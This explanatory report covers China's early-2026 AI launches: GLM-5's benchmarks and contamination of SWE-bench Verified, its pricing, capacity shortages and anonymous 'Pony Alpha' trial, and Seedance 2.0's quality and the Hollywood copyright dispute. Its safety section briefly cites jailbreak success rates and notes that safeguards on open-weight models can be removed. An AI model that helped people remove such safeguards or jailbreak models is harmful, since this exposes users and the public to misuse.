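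OpenAI also found that models had seen answers in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text word for word, for at least some of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID number to do this.

About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If they were all impossible, a model that didn't remember the answers could score at most about 84%. By September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%. To score that on all 500 problems, a model has to pass at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. OpenAI calls those problems "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable, but they would be much easier for a model that remembers the answers.

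OpenAI had some interest in retiring a test on which Anthropic was ahead, but it also published evidence against its own model, and its examples are convincing. It did not examine GLM-5 or any other Chinese model. But GLM-5's training data included many real software problems with proposed fixes, and the SWE-bench problems come from 12 well-known public projects, so GLM-5 may well have seen some of the answers too. If all the leading models have seen some answers, the ranking could still be roughly right, but differences of three or four points mean very little.

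OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later reported that the best models' scores on the test's public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so SWE-bench Pro may not stay useful for long either.

### Safety testing

The evaluation section of Zhipu's technical report covers reasoning, coding, agent work and everyday abilities such as translation. It has no results on whether GLM-5 refuses dangerous requests or can be tricked into answering them. It includes CyberGym, a test of hacking-related skills that uses real security flaws in software. GLM-5 succeeded at 43.2% of the test's 1,507 tasks, up from 23.5% for GLM-4.7. This is progress in coding, as Zhipu presents it, but attackers can use the same skill. Zhipu published nothing about how it prevents that misuse.

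The one independent safety rating of GLM-5 is of limited use. *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026), from the Zurich group EuroSafeAI, gives the model 63 out of 100, or "fair". This is the average of four scores: 96 for resisting propaganda and other political manipulation, 82 for defending democratic values, 73 for human rights, and 0 for resisting false versions of history. EuroSafeAI calls the data preliminary and does not give the number of questions. It's hard to tell whether GLM-5 failed every question about history or merely did worse than other models without knowing how EuroSafeAI calculated the zero. None of the four scores measures whether GLM-5 helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and no public test of the model seems to measure this either.

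Safety results for similar models are a poor substitute for results on GLM-5 itself. In February, *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) measured how often models gave harmful responses. GLM-4.7 did so 3.0% of the time when asked directly and 2.4% of the time under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 0.33% when asked directly to 9.6% under jailbreaks. GLM-5 is a new base model with new training, so it could be better or worse than GLM-4.7.

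The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a later model, GLM-5.2, in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Zhipu had reported no safeguard results for that model either, and that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. The same is true of GLM-5, so tests of what a model can do matter more than tests of what it will refuse.

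### How close GLM-5 came to the American models

The Decoder's *Chinese AI lab Zhipu releases GLM-5 under MIT license* cites a Stanford analysis in which Chinese models typically trail American ones by about seven months. The Decoder article argues that GLM-5 roughly halved that gap, since it came out about three months after the flagships in Zhipu's comparison. But the Hugging Face article points out that Zhipu omitted Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were already available. GLM-5 trailed Opus 4.6 by 10.8 points on SWE-rebench's January problems and by 2.5 on February's.

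The gap was probably longer than three months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had about the same overall capabilities as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. This suggests that GLM-5 had not matched GPT-5.2 in February, despite the table in its technical report. CAISI's results may be less favorable because it relies partly on private tests that no developer can have trained on.

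GLM-5 was arguably the best open-weight model overall for some weeks after its launch. It led other open-weight models on the Intelligence Index and in both sections of LMArena. No other open-weight model added to SWE-rebench by 15 April, including Qwen 3.5, did better on its fresh problems from February. GLM-5's lead there over DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025, was only 1.9 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the two models were too close to separate. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench, where DeepSeek was 17 points behind, and The Decoder concluded from the scores at launch that DeepSeek was losing ground.

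GLM-5 also lacked the kind of cost advantage that had made DeepSeek's R1 startling. It was much cheaper per token than Opus 4.6, but it used far more tokens on the February problems, so each problem cost about two-thirds as much as with Opus. GPT-5.2, at its medium setting, used fewer than half as many tokens as GLM-5 and was cheaper per problem, so a company already using it for this kind of work could not have saved money by switching to GLM-5.

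## What developers did with GLM-5

Before Zhipu published any of these scores, developers had used GLM-5 for five days without being told who made it. It appeared on OpenRouter on Friday 6 February as "Pony Alpha", a free model with a 200,000-token context window. According to OpenRouter's listing, *Pony Alpha* (2026), the provider logged every prompt and reply and could use them to improve the model.

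Pony Alpha handled more than 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to the Hugging Face article. That doesn't necessarily mean it had many users, because coding agents use tokens quickly. MiniMax's M2.5 averaged 3.52 million tokens per problem on SWE-bench Verified, and at that rate 40 billion tokens would cover about 11,000 problems. Zhipu also didn't give away very much. Agents' tokens are mostly input, so at GLM-5's later list price for input, the day's use would have cost somewhat more than $40,000.

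### How anonymous the trial was

In the GLM-5 technical report, Zhipu writes that hiding its name made the feedback "pure and unbiased" and let the model "transcend geopolitical biases". In the report's preliminary count of users' guesses, 25% thought Pony Alpha was Claude Sonnet 5, 20% thought it was a DeepSeek model, 10% guessed Grok, and the rest guessed GLM-5.

By Zhipu's own figures, the remaining 45% of guessers correctly identified the model as Zhipu's. Including those who guessed DeepSeek, about 65% believed the model was Chinese, and they could have judged it more harshly or more favorably for that reason. Zhipu doesn't give the number of guesses or say when people made them, and most users probably never guessed.

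Plenty of clues linked Pony Alpha to Zhipu. Kilo, which makes a coding tool and also offered the model for free, described it as a specialised evolution of one of the most beloved open-source models from a "global lab". The model called itself GLM in reply to certain prompts. Zhipu had promised GLM-5 for around Lunar New Year, and some users noticed that the Year of the Horse was about to begin. The name Pony Alpha suggests that Zhipu had the holiday in mind by 6 February.

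In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, published on 8 February, the blogger davedean (2026) used token counts to investigate which model family Pony Alpha belonged to. Each company's models split text into tokens in their own way, and OpenRouter reports how many tokens a request used. Adding the word "elephant" to a prompt, for example, raises the count by one if the model has a single token for the word, and by four if the model splits it into four pieces. davedean tried 17 strings and compared the counts with those of four known model families.

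Six of the strings gave the same token count in every family, so they could not help identify the model. On the other 11, Pony Alpha matched GLM-4 ten times, Qwen five times, and DeepSeek and Llama four times each. A 15-digit number became nine tokens only in Pony Alpha and GLM. The one mismatch with GLM-4 was a row of three emoji, which davedean interpreted as a sign that Zhipu had slightly updated its tokenizer for a new model. The test can identify a family but not a version, so Pony Alpha could in principle have been a GLM-4.8. Two days later, Taibo's *Insiders* (2026) identified it as GLM-5, citing people who knew of the project.

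Hiding the model's name could not have removed the trial's other biases. The model was free, which makes people forgiving, and the developers who chose to try it were curious about an unknown model and willing to let an unidentified provider keep their code. That would have excluded someone working at a bank, for example. LMArena's blind votes are much better evidence for a comparison without brand names.

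The trial was still useful to Zhipu, which could see whether its servers held up, what people wanted from the model and where it failed, in thousands of real jobs that no benchmark contains. A quarter of the guessers found it plausible that Anthropic had made the model, which they probably wouldn't have if it had been bad at writing code. After the reveal, OpenRouter posted that the model had succeeded at many agent tasks, according to the World Internet Conference.

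The World Internet Conference also took the secrecy as a sign of Chinese developers' growing confidence, though American companies had tested models anonymously earlier. The Hugging Face article lists Quasar Alpha, which turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Sherlock Alpha, which was Grok 4.1 Fast. Zhipu evidently liked the results, since it ran another anonymous trial, Ox Alpha, in August.

### What subscribers paid

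Paying customers are better evidence of demand than interest in a free model. Zhipu sells the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for using its models in coding tools, in Lite, Pro and Max tiers. It had been rationing the plan since 23 January, releasing a limited number of subscriptions at 10 every morning, according to 新浪网's *2026国内AI编程订阅横评* (2026), a comparison of such plans on the Sina news site. Zhipu was therefore already turning customers away almost three weeks before it released GLM-5.

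*Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (Li and Cash, 2026) reported that Zhipu raised the price of its coding plan by at least 30% for new subscribers on 12 February, effective immediately, citing rapid growth in users. Existing subscribers kept their old price. Overseas prices for the plan rose by 30% to 60%, according to TrendForce's *Rising Costs and Demand Drive China's LLM Price Jump* (2026), which called this the first significant price rise for a Chinese model that year.

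The monthly list prices in China are more complicated. jia.je's *Coding Plan*, a developer's dated log of subscription terms, records both the old and new prices. The prompt numbers in this table are the maximum a subscriber could send in five hours.

| Tier | Before 12 February | From 12 February | Change in price | Change in price per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 40 yuan, 120 prompts | 49 yuan, 80 prompts | +22.5% | +84% |
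| Pro | 200 yuan, 600 prompts | 149 yuan, 400 prompts | −25.5% | +12% |
| Max | 400 yuan, 2,400 prompts | 469 yuan, 1,600 prompts | +17% | +76% |

No list price rose by 30%, and Pro became cheaper. Zhipu's 30% figure may include discounts it withdrew at the same time. The bigger change was that Zhipu cut every usage quota by a third.

Two days later Zhipu added a weekly limit of four times the five-hour quota and began counting each GLM-5 prompt as three. The old plan had no weekly limit. jia.je estimated that running continuously, as an agent can, could have used 5,760 million tokens a month on the old Lite plan, compared with 152 million on the new one using GLM-5. jia.je decided to keep the old plan and stay with GLM-4.7.

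The price increase fits Zhipu's account of strong demand, because a company that is already turning customers away can raise prices without losing sales. It doesn't show how strong that demand was, since Zhipu gave no subscriber numbers.

### The shortage and the apology

Traffic surged within hours of the release. Users faced queues, slow replies and stuttering, and Zhipu expanded its clusters of Chinese chips several times but still could not meet demand, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand*. In mid-February, Zhipu publicly offered to open its core technical interfaces to chipmakers so that they could tune GLM-5 together, and invited companies with large stocks of computing power to help run the model.

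On 16 February Zhipu slightly loosened the limits it had introduced two days earlier. The weekly quota rose to five times the five-hour quota, and a GLM-5 prompt now counted as two prompts outside the busy hours of 2 to 6 p.m. Zhipu had opened GLM-5 to Max subscribers first, so Lite subscribers did not have it yet. With access, a Lite subscriber could have sent between 133 and 200 GLM-5 prompts a week under the new limits.

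Zhipu apologised over the weekend of 21 and 22 February. It admitted three mistakes, Zhong reported in Hong Kong's The Standard: it had not made the rules clear, had rolled GLM-5 out too slowly, and had designed the upgrade for existing users badly. "This time, we truly fell short," it wrote. On the first point, anyone who subscribed on 12 February had paid before Zhipu published the weekly limit or the triple rate for GLM-5.

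Max users had full access by then, and Pro users could expect restrictions at busy times. Lite users would get GLM-5 in stages after the holiday, during off-peak hours. Lite and Pro subscribers could cancel before 6 March and request a refund. Zhipu's shares fell by almost 23% in a day around the time of the apology. According to jia.je, Zhipu gave subscribers a credit worth 15 days of fees on 7 March. In mid-March it still expected to bring GLM-5 to Lite only by the end of the month. It removed GLM-5 from the plan on 9 April, two weeks after adding GLM-5.1, so Lite, the cheapest tier, could have had GLM-5 for a few weeks at most.

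GLM-5's open licence let other companies sell access to the model while Zhipu could not meet demand. Alibaba added it to its own coding subscription on 24 February. This shortened developers' wait, but some of the demand Zhipu had created went to a competitor.

Demand exceeded Zhipu's capacity, but if that capacity was small, modest demand could have caused the shortage. The shortage also isn't evidence of how popular GLM-5 was compared with models from ByteDance or Alibaba, which have far more computers.

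### Why agents need so much computing

A chatbot user asks a question, reads the answer and thinks for a while before asking another. An agent calls the model again as soon as it has the result of its last step, resending nearly everything so far. If the first request has $c$ tokens and every step adds $d$ more, then over $n$ steps the model reads

$$nc + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. Suppose that a coding agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 1,000 at each of 50 steps. It will have read about 2.2 million tokens by the end. A chatbot answering one short question might handle 1,000.

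Caching reduces the real difference in cost. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Wire China that agents raise the cost of serving each user by 10 to 100 times. Agents also make mistakes and start again, which uses more computing for the same result.

Even cached text is not free. OpenCode Go, another coding subscription, assumes for one recent model that an average request contains 420 new input tokens, 66,000 cached ones and 200 tokens of output, according to jia.je. Since July Zhipu has charged subscribers in points, and a cached token costs a quarter as much as a new one. At its rates for GLM-5.3, that request would cost

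$$\frac{420 \times 6.9 + 66{,}000 \times 1.7 + 200 \times 24}{10{,}000} \approx 12 \text{ points},$$

and 94% of this is for text the model has read before.

A flat monthly fee makes this worse for the seller. A ride-hailing company can lose money on early customers and hope that scale will make up for it, but heavy use of AI, as Zhao put it, "does not dilute costs, but intensifies them". Anthropic had similar trouble with subscribers who connected Claude to outside agent tools, and stopped them.

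### OpenRouter's token counts

American models led OpenRouter's public rankings until the week of 9 to 15 February, when Chinese models handled more tokens for the first time. The gap widened the following week, when Chinese models handled 5.16 trillion tokens and American models 2.7 trillion, according to figures that CGTN (2026) reported. In the last week of February, M2.5 was first with about 1.7 trillion tokens, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Flash with 997 billion and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 798 billion. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 had more than 600 billion each.

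AIgazine gives higher weekly figures, presumably for a different seven days: 2.45 trillion tokens for M2.5, 1.21 trillion for K2.5 and 881 billion for GLM-5. Its figure of 61% for the Chinese share covers only the ten most-used models on OpenRouter. These three models, all released since late January, accounted for 86% of the Chinese total in that top ten, so the new launches and the Chinese lead are clearly connected.

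Developers may have spent more on GLM-5 than on M2.5, even though M2.5 ranked higher with nearly three times as many tokens, because M2.5 was much cheaper. If almost all the tokens were input, GLM-5's 881 billion would cost about $880,000 at list prices, while M2.5's 2.45 trillion would cost $370,000, or $735,000 for the fast version. This estimate ignores discounts for cached text, cheaper hosts and free offers. Kilo's *The Secret is Out*, for example, announced that GLM-5 would be free in its tool for a limited time after the reveal.

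Chinese models still led in August, with more than 60% of a weekly total above 20 trillion tokens, according to Minevich (2026) in *The AI 'death zone' is here*, a commentary in Fortune. Sinolytics, a consultancy, counted more than four times as many tokens for Chinese models as for American ones. That ratio would put the Chinese share of the two countries' total above 80%, so the two sources probably used different weeks or different sets of models. Sinolytics also attributes a jump of about 150% in weekly tokens to free offers from Tencent and Nvidia.

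GLM-5 soon lost its place among the most-used models on OpenRouter. In July the top five were all Chinese, from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot, but none was from Zhipu, which makes GLM-5. Developers on the platform had adopted Chinese models as a group, but they switched between them within months.

Developers who use OpenRouter are also unusual, because the service suits people who like to compare models and switch between them. They are probably more sensitive to price than most. A company that has settled on one model usually buys from its maker. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that most users of Anthropic's API don't go through OpenRouter, and another replied that this must be true of every model maker. It may still be more true of American companies, which have many large business customers. The rankings also leave out chatbot apps and subscriptions bought directly,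 including Zhipu's Coding Plan, whose customers overwhelmed the company.

OpenRouter is tiny compared with the whole market. China alone used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March, according to National Data Administration figures in *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* (Ma, 2026). The ten leading models in AIgazine's count together handled about 1.2 trillion a day, less than 1% of that. CGTN was therefore wrong to describe the February figures as "global token usage". They are good evidence that Chinese models gained ground among independent developers, many of them outside China, but weak evidence about anyone else.

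### Whether the price war ended

Zhipu kept raising prices through the spring and summer. On 8 April it charged 8% to 17% more for GLM-5.1, which AlgeriaTech's *The Price War Is Over. The Revenue War Has Begun* took as a sign that an era was ending. Four days later it raised the price of its cheapest Coding Plan outside China from $10 to $18 a month. In June it listed GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. That is about 40% above GLM-5's launch price.

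Larger companies also raised prices. The Wire China reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent each announced several increases from late March, and that some of Tencent's prices rose as much as fourfold. Alibaba stopped selling its cheapest coding plan to new customers on 20 March. It offered the next cheapest, at 200 yuan a month, in daily batches that sold out within minutes.

Chinese AI companies began raising API prices before GLM-5. TrendForce notes that Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun all raised some prices in 2025, when more companies were giving up on price cuts. Zhipu's February increase got more attention because it came with a flagship launch and because Zhipu attributed it to heavy demand.

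At the end of July, Zhipu reopened the Coding Plan without the daily limit and said its infrastructure had grown. 吕 (2026) reported in *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅* that the company was also building a one-gigawatt data centre that would use only Chinese AI chips. Lite now cost 118 yuan a month, Pro 538 and Max 1,078. Ma points out that Pro cost more than 3.6 times as much as before.

The price of the Lite plan rose by 140%, and subscribers got a better model but not many more tokens. The Lite quota of 16 February came to between 44 and 67 million tokens of GLM-5 a week, if one prompt used about 333,000 tokens, as jia.je estimated in January. The new Lite plan allows roughly 50 to 100 million tokens of GLM-5.3 if 95% of the input is cached.

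DeepSeek kept its prices low for longest. It launched V4 Pro in April at $3.48 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Wire China that DeepSeek could afford this partly because it had no public shareholders and no other businesses to run. By August the price had fallen to 6 yuan, less than a dollar. On 17 August DeepSeek raised it to 27 yuan at busy times and 13.5 yuan at others, according to jia.je. The busy-time price was four and a half times what DeepSeek had charged the week before, but only about a tenth more than the April price.

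Other prices kept falling, especially for smaller models. MiniMax permanently halved the price of its M3 a week after releasing it in June. Its M3.1-Flash, released in October, costs the same as M2.5 for input and half as much for output. Zhipu itself introduced GLM-5.3-Flash in August at a tenth of GLM-5.3's price. American companies were also cutting prices by then, partly because customers were leaving for Chinese models. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest model by 80%.

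The price war had paused only for the best models. A shortage of computing capacity seems to explain the pause better than a change of mind about low prices, since companies raised prices most while they were rationing subscriptions. In November, companies began to reverse some of the increases. Alibaba cut the top tier of its personal subscription from 499 yuan to 312 and enlarged the quotas, which made each unit of use about 43% cheaper. Two weeks later, Zhipu opened GLM-5.4 to all Coding Plan subscribers and gave most of them one and a half times the usual quota for it, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

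## Seedance 2.0 and the evidence of public attention

Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video generator, was the launch that the general public noticed that month, while few people outside software development would have noticed the rush for GLM-5. Clips made with Seedance 2.0 began to spread after 7 February, when ByteDance opened a test version in China on Jimeng, its AI image and video app (called Dreamina abroad).

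### What Seedance 2.0 does

Seedance 2.0 makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds with speech, sound effects and music. Users describe what they want in text and can add up to twelve image, video and audio files, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0*. They can also tell the model what to take from each file. For example, someone could upload a drawing of a knight, a photo of a street and a shaky phone video of a dog, then ask for the knight to run down the street with the camera moving as it did in the dog video.

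Seedance 2.0 can generate several shots in one clip. In AI video, a character's face or clothes often change when the camera angle does, which makes it hard to tell a story. Seedance 2.0 is much better at keeping them the same. ByteDance has not explained how, but one likely reason is that the model produces all the shots together, so each can draw on the others and on the same reference images.

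ByteDance has not disclosed Seedance 2.0's architecture, size, training data or methods, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) does mention a "sparse architecture", which usually means something like a mixture of experts.

*Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), the ByteDance team's paper on the previous version, describes a "dual-branch" diffusion transformer. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture or video is left. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, lets each part of the video use information from the others. One branch produces the picture and the other the sound, and a module connects them so that lips match words. TechNode (2026) attributes the same design to version 2.0, but ByteDance calls the new design "unified", so it may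 have merged the two branches.

Some information about the model's size has leaked. Cheng's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, an English version of a 36Kr investigation, reports that Zeng Yan, who leads the Seedance team, wanted at least 200 billion parameters. Some colleagues thought roughly 100 billion was safer because computing power was short. Zeng's view prevailed, but the article doesn't give the final number.

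Training began in December 2025, and the model's identifier ends in 260128, which appears to be a date. If so, ByteDance had this version ready on 28 January, about two weeks before the official launch, and had some freedom to choose the launch date.

### Kling 3.0

Kling 3.0 comes from Kuaishou, ByteDance's main competitor in short video. It also combines several kinds of input, produces sound and keeps characters consistent across cuts. Kling had been ahead for most of the previous year. As Cheng explains, Kuaishou built it as a video model from the start, while one of ByteDance's teams had extended an image generator to handle video.

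The Seedance team's paper on the new model, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), compares the two on videos made from text alone, with ratings from 1 to 5:

| | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.39 |
| Following instructions about the picture | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.59 |
| Visual style | 3.67 | 3.36 | 3.19 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.88 |
| Match between sound and picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.91 |
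| Following instructions about the sound | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.69 |

ByteDance designed this test and recruited the raters, so the size of the lead is doubtful. Kling came closest when animating an existing image, scoring 3.18 to Seedance's 3.31 for staying faithful to the original. ByteDance also admits that Seedance can distort sound, get lip movements wrong when several people speak, and struggle to keep several characters consistent.

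Outside evidence points the same way. Arena, the site formerly called LMArena, also has people vote between pairs of anonymous videos. On 8 April Seedance 2.0 ranked first for videos made from text, with a preliminary rating of 1450. Google's Veo 3.1 was second with 1371, and no version of Kling was in the top five. On the Elo scale, a 79-point gap means voters would prefer Seedance to Veo about 61% of the time. For videos made from an image, Seedance led the second-placed model, from xAI, by only 29 points, which means voters would prefer it about 54% of the time. These leads are clear, but much smaller than the gap of "two full generations" that one American developer, quoted in Asia Society's *China 5*, saw between Chinese video models and the American ones available to the public.

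### How much attention it drew

domain-b's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video AI draws attention* reports that hashtags about Seedance 2.0 drew tens of millions of views. That is a lot for software, though the biggest topics on Weibo get hundreds of millions. Abroad, several demonstration clips passed a million views each. Lu's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes viral as foreign users seek access* describes people outside China sharing guides to getting around the rule that limited access to mainland users. Some sellers claimed to have made more than $8,000 in two days from accounts and credits.

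Elon Musk commented "It's happening fast", according to *ByteDance's new AI video model goes viral*, a Reuters story carried by Devdiscourse. Reuters later counted this as praise, but it is at least as much a remark about the speed of progress. Feng Ji, who runs the studio behind the hit game *Black Myth: Wukong*, praised Seedance more clearly, calling it the strongest video model on the planet.

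The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, made the strongest claim. Its editorial of 11 February, reprinted by the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality as *Seedance 2.0 showcases both the ‘fertile ground’ and the ‘highlight moments’* (2026), recalls the American debate over whether DeepSeek's R1 was a "Sputnik moment" and claims that Seedance and similar innovations have "gone even further". It argues that DeepSeek had shown a cheap way to train models, while Seedance showed that AI had visible commercial prospects.

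The editorial is useful evidence of how Beijing wanted people to see the launch, but not of how people abroad saw it. Only people in mainland China could officially use the model, although the editorial cites the trial homepage's nine languages as evidence that the release was simultaneous in China and abroad.

Public attention to GLM-5 is harder to measure than attention to Seedance 2.0. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that "Zhipu's new model tops global rankings" became a popular topic during the holiday season, but doesn't give a view count. Press coverage of both launches lacked search figures from Baidu, WeChat or Google, which would have allowed a fairer comparison than hashtags and scattered view counts.

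The reporting still suggests a large difference in attention. In a story in The Star, Bloomberg reports that demonstrations of Seedance were widely shared online, while GLM-5 received positive feedback from developers. In its list of holiday launches, Reuters compares Seedance with DeepSeek's rise and describes GLM-5 only by its capabilities. One would expect this difference regardless of the models' quality, because anyone can judge a ten-second fight scene, but a programmer needs several hours to judge a coding agent.

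Demand exceeded supply for both GLM-5 and Seedance 2.0. Zhipu rationed its coding subscription, and Cheng reports that Seedance users waited up to ten hours over the holiday for a clip of 12 to 15 seconds. Those queues are better evidence of interest than hashtags because users gave up more of their time, but the waits also depended on how many chips ByteDance had assigned to Seedance.

### A voice from a photograph

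The first trouble for Seedance 2.0 came from Pan Tianhong, an admirer of the model and a popular video creator who founded the media company MediaStorm. He uploaded a photo of his face but no recording of his voice, and the model produced a video in which he spoke in a voice very close to his own. In another test, the model showed parts of his company's office building that were not in the picture he had uploaded, ChinaTalk reports.

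ByteDance suspended the feature within three days of opening the test, according to Sixth Tone, and blocked realistic human faces in uploads. In its launch post, ByteDance says users must verify their identity or have legal authorisation to use a real person's portrait.

Since a photograph contains no voice, the model must have learned to connect Pan's face with his voice and his office, almost certainly from videos he had published.

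### The studios' complaints

On 11 February Ruairi Robinson posted a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and said he had made it with a two-line prompt. Within days, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the use of its members' voices and faces.

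Users were sharing Seedance 2.0 videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). Disney and Paramount sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters, and Warner Bros., Netflix and Sony followed. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was adding safeguards.

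That did not satisfy the MPA. On 20 February it sent its own letter, its first to a major AI company, asking for "far more than general statements". It gave ByteDance a week to describe in writing what it had done, as Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports.

The studios complained that Seedance produced videos of their characters and that ByteDance had trained the model on their films. Warner Bros. called the training "a deliberate design choice", according to ArcaMax. ByteDance could reduce the first problem by blocking certain requests and uploads, but this would not address the second, because filters don't remove what the model has already learned.

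The dispute led ByteDance to suspend a global launch planned for mid-March while engineers added safeguards, according to a report by The Information summarised in CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026). Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) confirmed the pause on 16 March, citing people close to the company.

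It was short, and by 26 March ByteDance had begun releasing the model abroad through CapCut, its video editor, according to the OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026). The release soon reached the United States. CapCut blocked uploaded images of real faces and copyrighted characters, and ByteDance added a watermark to the videos.

ByteDance and the MPA signed an agreement on 17 August, a month after the release of Seedance 2.5. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that the agreement covers the company's video and image generators, which people can now use through TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* notes that the two sides did not publish the details.

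In the statements quoted in PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026), both sides mention guardrails and further cooperation, but not a licence, a payment or the films ByteDance may already have used. The agreement therefore seems to address the first complaint and leave the second open, although no studio is known to have sued over Seedance.

Ted Entertainment, which runs YouTube channels, is suing ByteDance in the United States, accusing it of copying YouTube videos to train AI models. The model it names is MagicVideo, not Seedance. In early October a federal judge allowed the case to go ahead, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026).

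### Whether Douyin's videos explain the quality

Many commentators credited Seedance 2.0's quality to Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, whose enormous library no American start-up could match. ChinaTalk calls data the most plausible explanation, reasoning that video models have similar designs and Chinese companies have fewer good chips, so some other advantage must make up for the shortage. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, told China Daily that ByteDance's short-video platforms partly explained the model's quality.

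Neither appears to have had inside knowledge. ChinaTalk also cites software engineers quoted in the South China Morning Post, but one of its readers pointed out that the person in that story doesn't work for ByteDance.

People who did have inside knowledge told 36Kr nearly the opposite. According to Cheng, the team used "almost no Douyin data". It instead bought large amounts of film and television and used language models to break them down into scripts and storyboards. It chose films with a lot of running and jumping to teach movement, and recorded video games. More than 1,000 people evaluated the data for Seedance alone.

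These sources are anonymous, and ByteDance might prefer not to tell Douyin's users that it trains on their videos. But it would be odd to make up a claim about training on film and television while Hollywood was complaining. Buying the material also does not necessarily give ByteDance the right to train on it.

The history also counts against Douyin's video library as the main explanation. ByteDance had the same library when it made Seedance 1.0 and 1.5, and both trailed Kling. Google owns YouTube, but Veo still lost to Seedance in Arena's votes. According to 36Kr, the changes between versions 1.5 and 2.0 were in the model's size and in how ByteDance chose and labelled the data.

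Pan Tianhong's test shows that some online video went into the training, but people have probably copied such a popular creator's work all over the internet. Douyin may have helped ByteDance more in selling the model than in training it, since makers of AI dramas can show their work on the app.

### The nearest match to DeepSeek

Of the holiday launches, Seedance 2.0 has the best claim to repeating what DeepSeek did a year earlier. Ordinary people talked about it, people outside China tried to get access to it, and Hollywood felt threatened enough to involve lawyers. Ynet's *China delivers another ‘DeepSeek moment’* limits the comparison with the phrase "this time for Hollywood", which makes it easier to defend.

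The interest also lasted beyond the holiday. The head of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud division, told 36Kr that by July Seedance had brought in more than half of the division's revenue that year from selling access to models. On one platform that offers several video models, Seedance replaced Kling as the most used, with about 70% of requests. Companies that make short dramas had an obvious financial reason to switch to AI. Cheng quotes an estimate that a 100-minute short drama costs 500,000 to 1 million yuan to film and a tenth of that to make with AI.

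But DeepSeek frightened investors because its model was cheap and anyone could download it. Seedance was closed, and in China it cost about 1 yuan ($0.15) per second of video, nearly twice as much as competing Chinese models. Abroad it cost $0.30 per second, or $4.50 for a 15-second clip. Zhipu could build DeepSeek's attention method into GLM-5 because DeepSeek had published it, but Kuaishou could learn much less from Seedance.

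There was also no shock like Nvidia's $593 billion loss, since an expensive model that needs a great deal of computing gives investors no reason to sell shares in a chipmaker. The shares that moved were mostly Chinese, and they rose. COL Group, a publisher that later became a Seedance customer, gained 20% on 9 February, the exchange's daily limit, according to *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.0, sparking major rally in AI stocks* (Shah, 2026).

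Seedance was also harder to access than DeepSeek. Americans could install DeepSeek's app, which let it reach the top of Apple's American store. Most people outside China saw Seedance only in other people's clips until late March, long after the holiday. They were also less likely to be surprised that the model was Chinese, since Kling had been among the best video generators for a year. Seedance came closest to DeepSeek in public attention, and it probably changed how Hollywood sees Chinese AI, but there is little sign that it changed foreign investors' minds.

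## What user counts show about the contest between chatbot apps

ByteDance got most of the attention for Seedance 2.0 for free, but it spent heavily to attract users to its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also spent heavily to promote their chatbots. Morgan Stanley estimates that the four companies spent more than 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) on holiday promotions, according to Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026).

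### What the companies gave away

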